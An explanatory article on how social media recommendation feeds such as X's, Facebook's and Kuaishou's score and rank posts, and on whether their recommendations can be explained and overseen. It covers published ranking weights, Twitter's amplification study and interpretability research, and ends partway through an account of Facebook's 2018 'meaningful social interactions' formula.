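# Explainability and human oversight of content-recommendation algorithms

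## How a feed chooses what to promote

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger pool. Such systems fill the Facebook and Instagram feeds, YouTube's home page, TikTok's "For You" page and the default timeline of X, formerly Twitter. The companies that run them often cannot fully explain why a particular post reached a particular person. Some researchers think the kind of software involved makes a full explanation impossible, while others think the companies could disclose much more than they do. People also disagree about whether paid reviewers, surveys and "not interested" buttons provide enough oversight, or whether laws and outside inspection are needed. Much of this disagreement depends on how a feed works.

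The first social media feeds were easy to explain because they showed the newest posts first. As platforms grew, Chris Meserole writes in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, the supply of posts outgrew users' free time, and anyone who wanted an audience could stay at the top of the feed by posting constantly. Engineers responded by writing rules to rank posts. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, scored each item by how close the user was to the poster, what type of item it was (photos ranked above text, for example) and how old it was. Facebook's staff set all of this by hand, according to an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Every major platform has since moved to machine learning, in which software predicts from past behaviour what a user is likely to respond to. The order matters a great deal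 because people rarely reach the bottom of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

### One post's route through the feed

X's feed is unusually well documented because the company has published parts of its code several times since 2023. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, followed a single reply through the 2025 version of the code. The reply's author has a blue check mark, which X sells by subscription, and the viewer does not follow that author.

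The first step, candidate retrieval, narrows millions of posts to hundreds or thousands. On X, it selects about 1,700, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from accounts the viewer doesn't. About 35 sources supply the second group, and the reply comes in through one of them.

Retrieval is rough because it has to be fast. X (2026), in the notes to a newer version of its code, describes a common design with two neural networks. One turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the largest totals move on to the next stage. The slower, more precise model used later never scores the posts that are dropped here, even those it would have rated highly.

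The feed then applies simple filters. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, new to this viewer, and not a duplicate of another candidate. X's newer version also drops posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words.

At this point the system has little more than the reply's identification number, so it fetches the facts that the ranking model needs. Engineers call these facts "features" and the fetching "hydration". The reply's features include the author's check-mark status and a precomputed measure of how well the post suits the viewer's interests. They also include labels from Grok, X's language model, for things like spam, gore and low quality, if X has switched on that labeling. Facebook's feed uses thousands of such signals, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*.

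The ranking model then predicts how this viewer would respond to the reply. The 2025 version produces 15 probabilities, including one each for a like, a reply and a repost. These responses are all forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as viewing time, likes, replies and shares. A weighted sum of the probabilities gives the post its score, which the system uses to order the candidates. A few multipliers then raise or lower the score, a step called rescoring.

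After scoring, further filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, violent or adult. The software then mixes the remaining posts with about twenty other kinds of item, such as advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026, describes how that version selects 50 posts to end up with 35, because some will fail late checks. The software then separates posts that are safe to place beside an advertisement from the rest. It can reorder posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones, which can undo some of the ranking.

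These details are specific to X, but Meserole's Brookings article describes much the same steps for large platforms, except that the check against content rules comes before retrieval. Narayanan finds that the major platforms' systems are far more similar than different. One difference is where the candidates come from. Facebook has drawn mainly on friends, groups and pages the user follows, while YouTube can consider any public video.

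### The score

Written out, the score is

S = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each p is a model's predicted probability of one response, each w is the weight the operator has put on that response, and each r is a rescoring factor. People choose the w's and r's. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" has the same basic structure.

When Twitter first published code in 2023, an accompanying file listed the weights. Bekavac and Mayer report that a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with weighed 150 times as much as a like. As a hypothetical example, the model might give a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, and a 0.1% chance of replying and getting a reaction from the author.

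| Response | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Reply the author engages with | 150 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Sum | | | 0.52 |

If the post is a reply from an account the viewer does not follow, the 2025 code by default multiplies its score by 0.75 for the unfollowed account and by another 0.75 for the reply, which lowers it from 0.52 to 0.29. This example illustrates the arithmetic rather than a real post's score, because it combines weights from 2023 with factors from 2025, and X can override the defaults. The double reduction may also be specific to the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a single factor of 0.75 in the August 2026 code, which applies to posts from unfollowed accounts and to replies from followed ones.

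A score of 0.29 matters only relative to the other candidates' scores. A competing post at 0.40 would have ranked below this one before rescoring, but ranks above it afterwards.

Likes are by far the most probable response in the table, but they contribute less than a fifth of the 0.52 total. Replies contribute the rest, although the model's estimated probability of a reply is only about one in a hundred. A feed with these weights favours posts that people reply to, whether they are pleased or angry, because the formula has no term for the mood of a reply.

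Operators change the weights often. Twitter kept them outside its code for that reason and had to publish them separately, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The weights that X published in August 2026 are different. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian-language report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. A reply now counts as much as ten likes, down from 27. With the invented probabilities above, likes and ordinary replies would now contribute 0.05 each, even with no change in the users or the model.

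Unwelcome responses carry much larger, negative weights: −43.2 for clicking "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. The report weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have made, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the viewer in the example had a one in ten thousand chance of reporting the post, that would take about 0.023 off the score, a little under half of what the chance of a like adds. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

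Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave them two to four times the audience. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, and their responses affect who sees it next, so the final increase in reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Only Twitter could have run the experiment needed to measure it.

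### Where the predictions come from

Engineers train the ranking model on logs of user behavior instead of telling it what makes a post appealing. Each time a feed shows someone a post, the platform records what that person did. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the predicted probabilities fit these records as well as possible. As Narayanan summarizes it, the prediction is based on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

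"Similar" here mostly means similar in behaviour. Two users are alike if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are alike if many of the same users have engaged with them. A new user has no such record, so the feed also uses their language, location and age at first. It likewise uses a new post's topic and text until people begin to respond to it. The record of engagement soon outweighs all of this other information. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years creates a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos, assuming that each video lasts 20 seconds and the person skips half of them.

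Matrix factorisation, an older technique, shows how software can learn people's tastes without naming them. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. All the top contestants came to use the technique. They arranged the ratings in a mostly blank grid, with a row for each user and a column for each film. The software then searched for numbers describing each film's traits and each user's taste for those traits that together reproduced the known ratings. The same numbers could then be used to fill in the blanks. One trait might correspond roughly to what a person would call "funny", but the method doesn't label it. Factorising a grid of billions of posts is too slow for a live social media feed, and platforms now use other methods, many of which still describe users and posts by long lists of learned numbers.

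A trained model becomes less accurate as events and tastes change, so platforms often retrain it on recent logs and also revise its design. Those logs come from feeds that the previous model arranged, so they contain no reactions to posts that people were never shown. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, and engineers have to separate the effect of position from real interest in the post.

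The predictions are weak for any one person. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with at below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so the 10% chance of a like in the worked example is high. Across millions of users, though, the same predictions let a platform identify posts that will do well with a large audience and match obscure posts to the few people who want them.

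"The algorithm" is shorthand for many models and rules. It includes retrieval and ranking models, classifiers that assign items to categories such as spam, and numbers that people set. X wrote in May 2026 that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from its system, relying mainly on one large model. That may accurately describe what goes into the ranking model, but it doesn't describe the whole feed. In the August code, Antipov found a factor that reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to as little as a quarter of its original value, and another that raises the scores of posts from authors with few followers. People at X chose those numbers and all the weights.

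### Demotion, eligibility rules and feedback

Platforms can limit a post's reach without deleting it. Demotion deliberately lowers a post's score so that fewer people see it, while an eligibility rule keeps the post out of recommendations. Platforms use both on what they call borderline content, which does not break their rules but which they have reason to think is offensive or harmful.

The effect of a demotion is hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post that spreads as users reshare it, and lowered the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% cut made almost no difference, but a 20% cut reduced the post's reach tenfold because the chain of resharing died out near its start. The model is simplified, but it shows why a small change to a score can greatly affect one post's reach and barely affect another's. A user whose post is demoted may never find out, since the post still appears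 in followers' feeds and its reach varies a lot anyway.

Under the eligibility rules in X's August 2026 code, posts with certain labels, including one from a spam classifier, stay visible to the author's followers but are no longer recommended to strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the reasoning. The classifier is set to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches innocent posts. A viewer loses little when a stranger's post is wrongly withheld, but wrongly hiding a post from an account the viewer follows takes away something they asked for. The result can baffle the author, whose regular audience responds as usual while new readers stop arriving.

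Users also influence the feed through implicit and explicit feedback. Implicit feedback comes from their behaviour, such as watching a video to the end or scrolling past it. Explicit feedback is what they state, in a survey or by clicking "not interested". Likes are hard to classify because they are recorded behaviour, but Meta counts them as something users tell it directly.

Platforms choose how to weigh these kinds of feedback, and X has changed its balance. Its 2023 formula appeared to give no credit for pausing over a post. Narayanan approved, arguing that people cannot help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. The August 2026 weights include 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

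Such a system logs clicks on "not interested" and trains its model on those logs. The model predicts how likely a person is to click "not interested" on a post, and that prediction has a negative weight in the post's score. One person's click can therefore lower the score for other people with similar habits. Antipov reports that X counts the click for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, which makes it harder for a group to lower a post's ranking by sharing its link and all clicking "not interested".

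### Three things people want explained

When X released its code in August 2026, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, listed questions that he wanted the public to be able to answer for themselves. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) quotes the questions as "Am I shadowbanned?", "Is X fair?" and "Why am I seeing this post?" "Shadowbanning" is the popular term for limiting a post's reach without telling its author. Each question needs different evidence to answer.

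Some questions concern a system's general aims, meaning what the operator has set it to maximise. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. It then switched to expected watch time because so many videos had misleading thumbnails. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits per day as common targets, because they measure the attention that a company can sell to advertisers. Aims are the easiest of the three to state. A list of responses and their weights describes most of a system's aims, and an operator can publish one without releasing any code.

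"Is X fair?" is a question about patterns across users. In a study of seven countries that Bekavac and Mayer cite, Twitter found that its own algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on research finding that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. A single recommendation can't reveal such a pattern, which can arise without any engineer intending it. It could come from the retrieval sources, the weights, a boost for paying accounts, or users' own habits, which the model copies. Studies of the posts that feeds show can establish that a skew exists, and Bekavac and Mayer argue that access to the code helps to find where in the system it arises.

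A viewer who asks "Why am I seeing this post?" and an author who asks "Am I shadowbanned?" about a single post are both asking about one particular recommendation. A label on the post may answer the author's question. The viewer's is harder to answer because the recommendation depends on the model's parameters, the viewer's history up to that moment, the settings then in force and the other posts competing with it. When Twitter published its code in 2023, it left out the trained models and the data behind them, which Narayanan thought it could not release without violating users' privacy. Users could see from the published weights exactly how much a probable reply counted towards a post's ranking, but not why the model thought a reply was probable.

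## The case that no one can fully explain a recommendation

Publishing the trained models would not have fully explained why a model predicted that a reply was likely. Many engineers and researchers think that even a company's own staff, with access to every parameter and log, could not give a complete answer. Someone with the model and the viewer's data can usually rerun the calculation and get the same score. But these engineers and researchers think no one can also give an explanation that a person can follow, starting from the viewer's past behaviour and naming everything that actually led to the post being shown. They point to several obstacles, and removing one would leave the others in place.

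### Numbers without names

Recommendations are hard to explain partly because the system represents users and posts as lists of numbers, called embeddings. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* that embeddings typically have no clear meaning, which makes a recommender hard to debug and trust.

Part of the reason is mathematical. In the simplest models, a prediction depends only on the product of the user's list and the item's list, and many different lists give the same product. Suppose the first number in each list measures comedy and the second measures action. A user who cares only about comedy might be (5, 0) and a mostly comic film (2, 1), so their product is 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. Rotating both lists by the same angle can turn the user into (3, −4) and the film into (2, −1). The product is 3 × 2 + (−4) ×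 (−1), which is still 10. Rotating every user and film this way leaves every prediction unchanged, but neither number measures comedy any more. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it does not favor the readable version.

Real embeddings are much longer. Even the miniature demonstration model that X released in May 2026 has embeddings of 256 numbers. X's software looks these numbers up through hash functions, which assign each item to a row in a table of limited size. Unrelated items can share a row and its numbers, so the software combines several lookups to tell them apart. An engineer who inspects one row may therefore see numbers shaped by many unrelated items.

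The ranking model then combines its inputs so that the effect of one can depend on others. A viewer's interest in football might raise the predicted chance of a like only for short videos, or only at weekends. Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals, and just one thousand would form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. A list of the three most important signals leaves these combinations out, and a list of them all would be too long for anyone to read.

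X designed its ranking model so that it cannot compare candidate posts with each other. A post gets the same prediction whatever else is in the batch, so an engineer can study that prediction on its own.

### Nine routes and one missing film

Another obstacle is overlap between retrieval routes, the sources that nominate candidates for recommendation. X, for example, has used about 35 routes for posts from unfollowed accounts. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system with nine routes and tried to work out which were responsible for particular recommendations.

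Their main example uses a real person's film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. One route nominates popular films, another nominates films that similar users liked, and so on. Each returns up to 200. The software merges the lists by giving each film i the score

s(i) = Σ wᵣ / (60 + rankᵣ(i))

where wᵣ is the weight of route r, rankᵣ(i) is the film's position on that route's list, and the sum covers the routes that nominated the film. The 200 films with the highest scores go to a ranking model called SASRec, and the user sees its top ten.

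Seven routes nominated *Mary Poppins* for this user, but the ranking model put it 15th, outside the top ten. Li and colleagues examined another route, SimpleX-I2I, which looks for films related to those in the user's history and had not nominated *Mary Poppins*. They ran the obvious test, switching the route off and rerunning everything that follows. The film rose from 87th to 81st in the merged list, but the ranking model still put it 15th, so by this test the route made no difference to the film's final rank.

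The test misses the route's influence because other routes can make up for its absence. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films, and enough of them remained candidates without it. Li and colleagues looked for a contingency, which is a set of other changes that leaves the outcome unchanged but makes the route decisive. The smallest was switching off three other routes, UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I. With those three off, *Mary Poppins* was still missing because it had lost too much support to reach the 200. Switching off SimpleX-I2I as well took support away from the film's rivals. *Mary Poppins* then returned to the 200, and the ranking model placed it sixth because fewer of the films the model rated higher were still there.

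Voting works the same way. If a committee of nine passes a motion by seven votes to two, no single member changed the result, but it would be odd to say that none of the seven was responsible. Each would have been decisive if two of the other six had voted no. Li and colleagues use Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure of degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest contingency. For each of the seven voters, k is 2, so each gets 1/3. SimpleX-I2I gets 1/4.

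They then ran the audit on 258,809 cases drawn from film ratings, reviews of beauty products and purchases from an online shop. In each case they took an item the user later chose and asked why it had or hadn't made the top ten. They tried three ways of building the candidate pool, one of which included a quota for each route. Switching off one component at a time identified only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components. The rest could be found only by making at least one further change at the same time. Allowing up to two further changes still found fewer than 40%.

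Averaging did not reliably identify the responsible components either. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common way of dividing credit, averages a component's effect over every possible order of switching the components off. When at least one component was responsible for keeping an item out, the component with the highest index was responsible only 25% to 61% of the time.

A complete search worked, but it took 512 reruns per request for nine routes. The number doubles with each extra route, so the same search over 35 sources would take about 34 billion reruns. Explanations also went out of date easily. Switching between any two of the three ways of building the pool changed whether an item made the top ten in at most 2.4% of cases. But even when an item was left out under both methods, the routes responsible often differed. On average, 21% to 54% of the routes appeared in only one of the two sets,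 depending on the data and the pair of methods.

These numbers come from a small reconstruction on public datasets and might be quite different on a live platform. Routes also mattered less often than the *Mary Poppins* example suggests. Between 90% and 98% of the missing items stayed missing whichever components Li and colleagues switched off, because either no route had nominated them or the ranking model placed them too low. The researchers did not try to explain the ranking model itself.

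*FunnelAudit* is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Li and colleagues had access to the whole pipeline and got exact answers about the routes, and a second program they wrote separately reproduced all 9.1 million outcomes they checked. Overlap makes the quick test fail, but a patient investigator can work around it in a small system that doesn't change between runs.

### A system that keeps changing

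Platforms keep changing large feeds by retraining them and adjusting their weights. Twitter's published list of weights had already changed once when Narayanan described it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. To explain a recommendation from last month, an engineer would need last month's version of everything that went into it.

Users can also be on different systems at the same time, because operators test new versions on part of their audience. In June 2025 the Chinese video platform Kuaishou was sending a quarter of its requests to a new kind of recommender, according to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A correct explanation of how that recommender chose a video would have been wrong for the other three quarters. Changes may be hard to trace even with full access to the system. Facebook's engineers took months to find the cause of a ranking failure in 2021 and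 2022.

This affects research as well as individual explanations. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of posts by members of the US Congress, warns that the algorithm used during the 2016 elections could have differed substantially from the one researchers measured in 2020.

Users and creators also change in response to the feed. Users' reactions to what they see train the next model. Creators notice which posts do well and make more like them, which gives the model more such posts to promote. If angry posts then fill the feed, the cause could be the ranking, the creators, the users or all three.

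### Twitter's experiment on itself

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, so they had far better access than any outsider.

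They wanted to know how much the ranking amplified politicians' posts. If a party's posts reached a fraction t of the users with ranked feeds and a fraction c of the control group, then

amplification = t/c − 1

An amplification of 0% means that ranking did not change reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. A post counted as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second.

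The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party. In every country except Germany, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than the largest mainstream left-wing party by a statistically significant margin. The difference was greatest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, which does not support the popular idea that ranking favours extremes.

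Even the pattern itself was hard to describe. When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. When ranking brings two politicians 100 extra readers each, their party gains 200 readers if those are different people but only 100 if they are the same people. Whether the algorithm favoured the right therefore depended on whether one measured parties or individual politicians.

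Users in the experiment's control group saw posts that people with ranked feeds had found and shared, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment kept changing the system it was measuring.

The researchers could not say what caused the political difference. In announcing the results, Twitter called the reason "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. It said it needed more analysis to tell whether the preference came from how the algorithm is built or how people use it. This is some of the best evidence available for the view that full explanation is out of reach, because the company had its own code, its own data and a larger randomised control group than any university could assemble.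 But the evidence shows only that the question was hard in 2021, and a longer investigation might have found the cause.

### A later search for the cause

Researchers outside the company have since tried to learn more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked feeds of 806 US users with the chronological feeds that the same users would have seen at the same moments. The researchers collected the feeds in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They found that ranking amplified anger and hostility towards political opponents. A 2023 version of the paper also reported that ranking amplified Musk's own account far more than any other.

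Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used this data to study why right-leaning accounts did better in the ranked feed. Even Democrats saw about twice as many right-leaning accounts there as expected from the accounts they followed. For the main analysis, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many participants saw each account in each feed.

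They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates each trait's separate contribution, on 2,667 accounts. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained the most visibility. Accounts that posted more agitating content, which stirs up conflict, also gained. Accounts that posted more about politics tended to lose visibility, as did those with the official check marks for businesses and governments. After accounting for these traits, they found that leaning right made no difference. Right-leaning accounts had posted more agitating content and received more of Musk's attention, which may be why they had seemed to benefit from their politics.

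This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it explains only part of what happened. Leaning left was still associated with a loss of visibility after the same adjustments. The regression accounted for about a quarter of the variation between accounts, and the rest could have many causes. Efstratiou and colleagues say their findings are not necessarily causal. For example, Musk may have replied to accounts that were already becoming more visible. His attention as Twitter's owner also can't explain the pattern from 2020, two years before the purchase.

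The study is more convincing about incentives. If stirring up conflict is associated with a larger audience, creators have a reason to do more of it. If they do, a later study would find more agitating posts on the platform and more reactions to them in the training data, and it would be even harder to tell which came first.

### One large model instead of many parts

The software has changed since those feeds were collected. The large model that replaced X's hand-engineered features is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It makes its predictions from a record of what the viewer liked, replied to and shared. Musk has described the feed as "purely AI" driven since November 2025, according to Social Media Today.

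After X published this code in January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued that the new version revealed less to the public than it seemed to (*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, 2026). Wiedemann points out that populist and far-right posts get a disproportionate share of reactions because they provoke people. A model that learns from those reactions will tend to promote such posts, even if nobody at X writes that preference into the code. Wiedemann inferred this from how the model learns and did not test the trained model, so it remains a hypothesis about X. But when a company replaces written rules with learned features, people can no longer find a preference for certain accounts just by reading the code, and have to run experiments on the model instead.

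X released a small trained model in May 2026, which makes some experiments possible. But the model has only two layers, so findings from it may not hold for the full-sized version.

Other companies have begun to replace the stages of the feed as well as the features. A generative recommender produces recommendations in much the way that a chatbot produces a sentence. Software first gives each video a semantic ID, a short code that it derives from the video's content, so that related videos should share the beginning of their codes. The model then reads the user's history and writes the code of a video to recommend, one symbol at a time. For a code of four symbols, *HASTE* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

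P(video) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃)

where every factor also depends on the user's history. Each symbol narrows the choice until one video is left.

Kuaishou's new recommender, OneRec, works this way. It takes the list of videos that a user has watched, liked or shared and produces a list of videos for a whole session (Deng and colleagues, 2025, *OneRec*). *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that OneRec does the work of retrieval and two rounds of ranking for about a tenth of the running cost. These savings make it likely that others will adopt similar systems. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related system in Kuaishou's shopping service serves more than 400 million people a day.

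Such a system is easier to explain in some ways because it has no overlapping routes, so the problem with *Mary Poppins* does not arise. *GR-LLMs* (2025), another survey, adds that a single model avoids errors passed between stages and conflicts between stages with different aims. But it is harder to explain in others because engineers lose the intermediate results. A conventional feed's logs can show which source nominated a post, the predicted probability of a reply, and how much that added to the score. OneRec's engineers instead adjust the model during training with a reward model, a second model that scores its output, so the balance between different aims is contained in the parameters. The model also composes the list as a whole, so the selection of one video can depend on the others. X's design prevents this when it scores posts.

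The codes are hard to read, even though engineers call them semantic. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested eight ways of making them on three categories of Amazon products. On average, only 32% of a product's ten nearest neighbours in the original embeddings were still close to it in the codes. The software almost always recognised a product after its description was reworded, but the exact code changed 38% of the time, so part of the code depends on incidental wording.

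YouTube and Meta have not gone as far. *PLUM* (2025) describes a language model that YouTube has launched to retrieve candidates by generating their codes, but leaves ranking for future work. Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use semantic IDs as an additional input to ordinary ranking models, according to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026). Meta reports in *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) that its advertising system switched in late 2025 to a design that uses longer records of each user's behaviour.

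Infobae's *Las redes sociales de Meta usarán LLM para mostrar contenido más personalizado* (2026) reported in January that Meta also plans to build language models into recommendations on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By July it had used one to scan every public Instagram post for topic and tone, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Says It Has Scanned Every Single Public Instagram Post* (2026). This might make some explanations easier, because people can understand a label like "a sarcastic post about football" more readily than a list of numbers. But the label doesn't explain why the ranking model predicted that a particular viewer would enjoy the post. Language models can also write fluent explanations for a recommendation, but these may not give the actual reasons for it.

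### Translating the numbers

Some researchers are trying to work out what the numbers mean after training. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that others first used to study language models. It rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, who work at Amazon, write a user's embedding u as

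u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Each d is a direction that stands for one type of behaviour, such as that of a dog lover or a new parent. Each w measures how strongly the user shows that behaviour, and most of them are zero. The directions overlap, and there may be more of them than numbers in the embedding, which is another reason no single number means much by itself. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce u as closely as possible with few nonzero w's. A language model then generates a candidate name for each direction from the users with the highest w for it.

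To test this against a known answer, Kozaczuk and colleagues invented 75 types of shopper. They had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary customers, each a mixture of two to six types, and trained a transformer recommender on those histories. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types from the recommender's embeddings. It was less accurate at estimating each customer's mixture. Its estimates had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true mixtures, where 1 is a perfect match and the best possible method of that kind would have scored 0.78.

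Nobody knows the true types of real customers, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the named entries could identify people who had reported a new baby or a house move. They searched purchase data from about 5,000 US consumers. The people they found were, on average, 5.3 times as likely as a random customer to have reported one of these events.

Arviv and colleagues got similar results with small recommenders for films and music. They found separate entries for horror, comedy, 1990s action films and plain popularity, although the models had no data on genres or dates. Some entries matched their genre better than others. In one film model, the 50 top-scoring films on the horror entry were all horror films. In another, only 48% of the top 50 on the crime entry were labelled as crime, though some of the rest were crime films without the label, and no entry matched action films in general.

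A name might fit an entry by coincidence, so researchers have tested whether changing the entry changes the recommendations. Arviv and colleagues increased one entry in Bob Dylan's embedding until he reached the top 30 for people who mainly listened to metal, pop or electronic music. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a recommender on Amazon fashion data and adjusted a few entries associated with women's products. This shifted the balance between women's and men's products in the recommendations but left most of each list the same.

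But the translation loses information, and recommendations computed from the translated embeddings differ from the real ones. Arviv and colleagues reduced the gap by training the autoencoder to reproduce the recommender's predictions as well as its embeddings. Past a certain point, a closer match made the entries harder to interpret, so an auditor would have to choose between a clearer description of the model and a more accurate one.

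Research on language models also casts some doubt on the method itself. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with random, untrained dictionaries sometimes did as well as trained ones, which suggests that an impressive set of entries can be partly an illusion. They ran a similar comparison on their invented shoppers, but not on the real data, and the trained version did better except with very short embeddings.

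These recommenders are all tiny compared with the ones behind social media feeds. Arviv and colleagues' film models used 20 numbers for each film, and the dataset has fewer than 4,000 films. The studies also describe what an embedding contains, but none traces a single recommendation through retrieval, ranking and rescoring to its place on the screen. The case that no one can fully explain a recommendation therefore largely stands for now, but the studies weaken any claim that the numbers are beyond human understanding. An operator could already use these methods to look for sensitive traits in its embeddings and remove them. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that anyone else who obtained the embeddings, along with some users' histories, could use them to search for new parents.

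## The case that much of the opacity is a choice

Twitter's recommendation algorithm once gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. People at the company chose that number, and the public could not see it until 2023. Learning it does not require interpreting an embedding. Some researchers think much of what seems mysterious about recommender systems is similar information that the company already has, or could easily find out, and doesn't disclose.

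In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that people can understand how social media algorithms work, though many assume they are too complicated. He compares them to cars, whose makers keep many details secret even though anyone can learn how a car works. It is just as easy to explain what engineers train a recommender to predict and what information they give it. Companies do withhold important details, but that is a separate problem from the details being hard to understand.

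In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, most people's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates. Twitter's unpublished weights were an example of the first, and embeddings are an example of the third.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and treats even the opacity of machine learning as a choice. An operator that deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and outsiders can ask why. A company may find it hard to explain why an advertisement reached a particular person, but it pays for the system because it can see that the system makes money. Kroll calls the inability to explain a single advertisement a design choice. Aircraft are complex too, yet their makers guarantee some behaviour, such as a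 wing surface always moving when the pilot moves a control. A similar guarantee for a feed could be that it never boosts posts it is supposed to demote. Facebook's feed boosted such posts in 2021, according to The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*.

Kroll wants companies to publish their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking the system adequate rather than explain every output, partly because such explanations can be "just-so" stories that make a wrong account sound right. An essay for the LSE Media Policy Project (2016) adds that even if nobody can understand an algorithm, people can still inspect its input data and restrict where companies use the algorithm.

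Engineers who have built recommenders sometimes find the "black box" label odd. They pick the input signals and test changes on large samples of users before adopting them, but they find it hard to predict how people will respond once a change reaches everyone.

### How Facebook chose its weights

Facebook's formula for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, is an unusually well-documented example of these choices. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, describes how Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took more than 1,300 internal documents to the authorities in 2021. Gizmodo has since published many of these "Facebook Papers". A Harvard archive makes more than 800 internal documents searchable, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

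Facebook introduced MSI in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said research had found that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the documents. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. A data scientist later wrote that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why".

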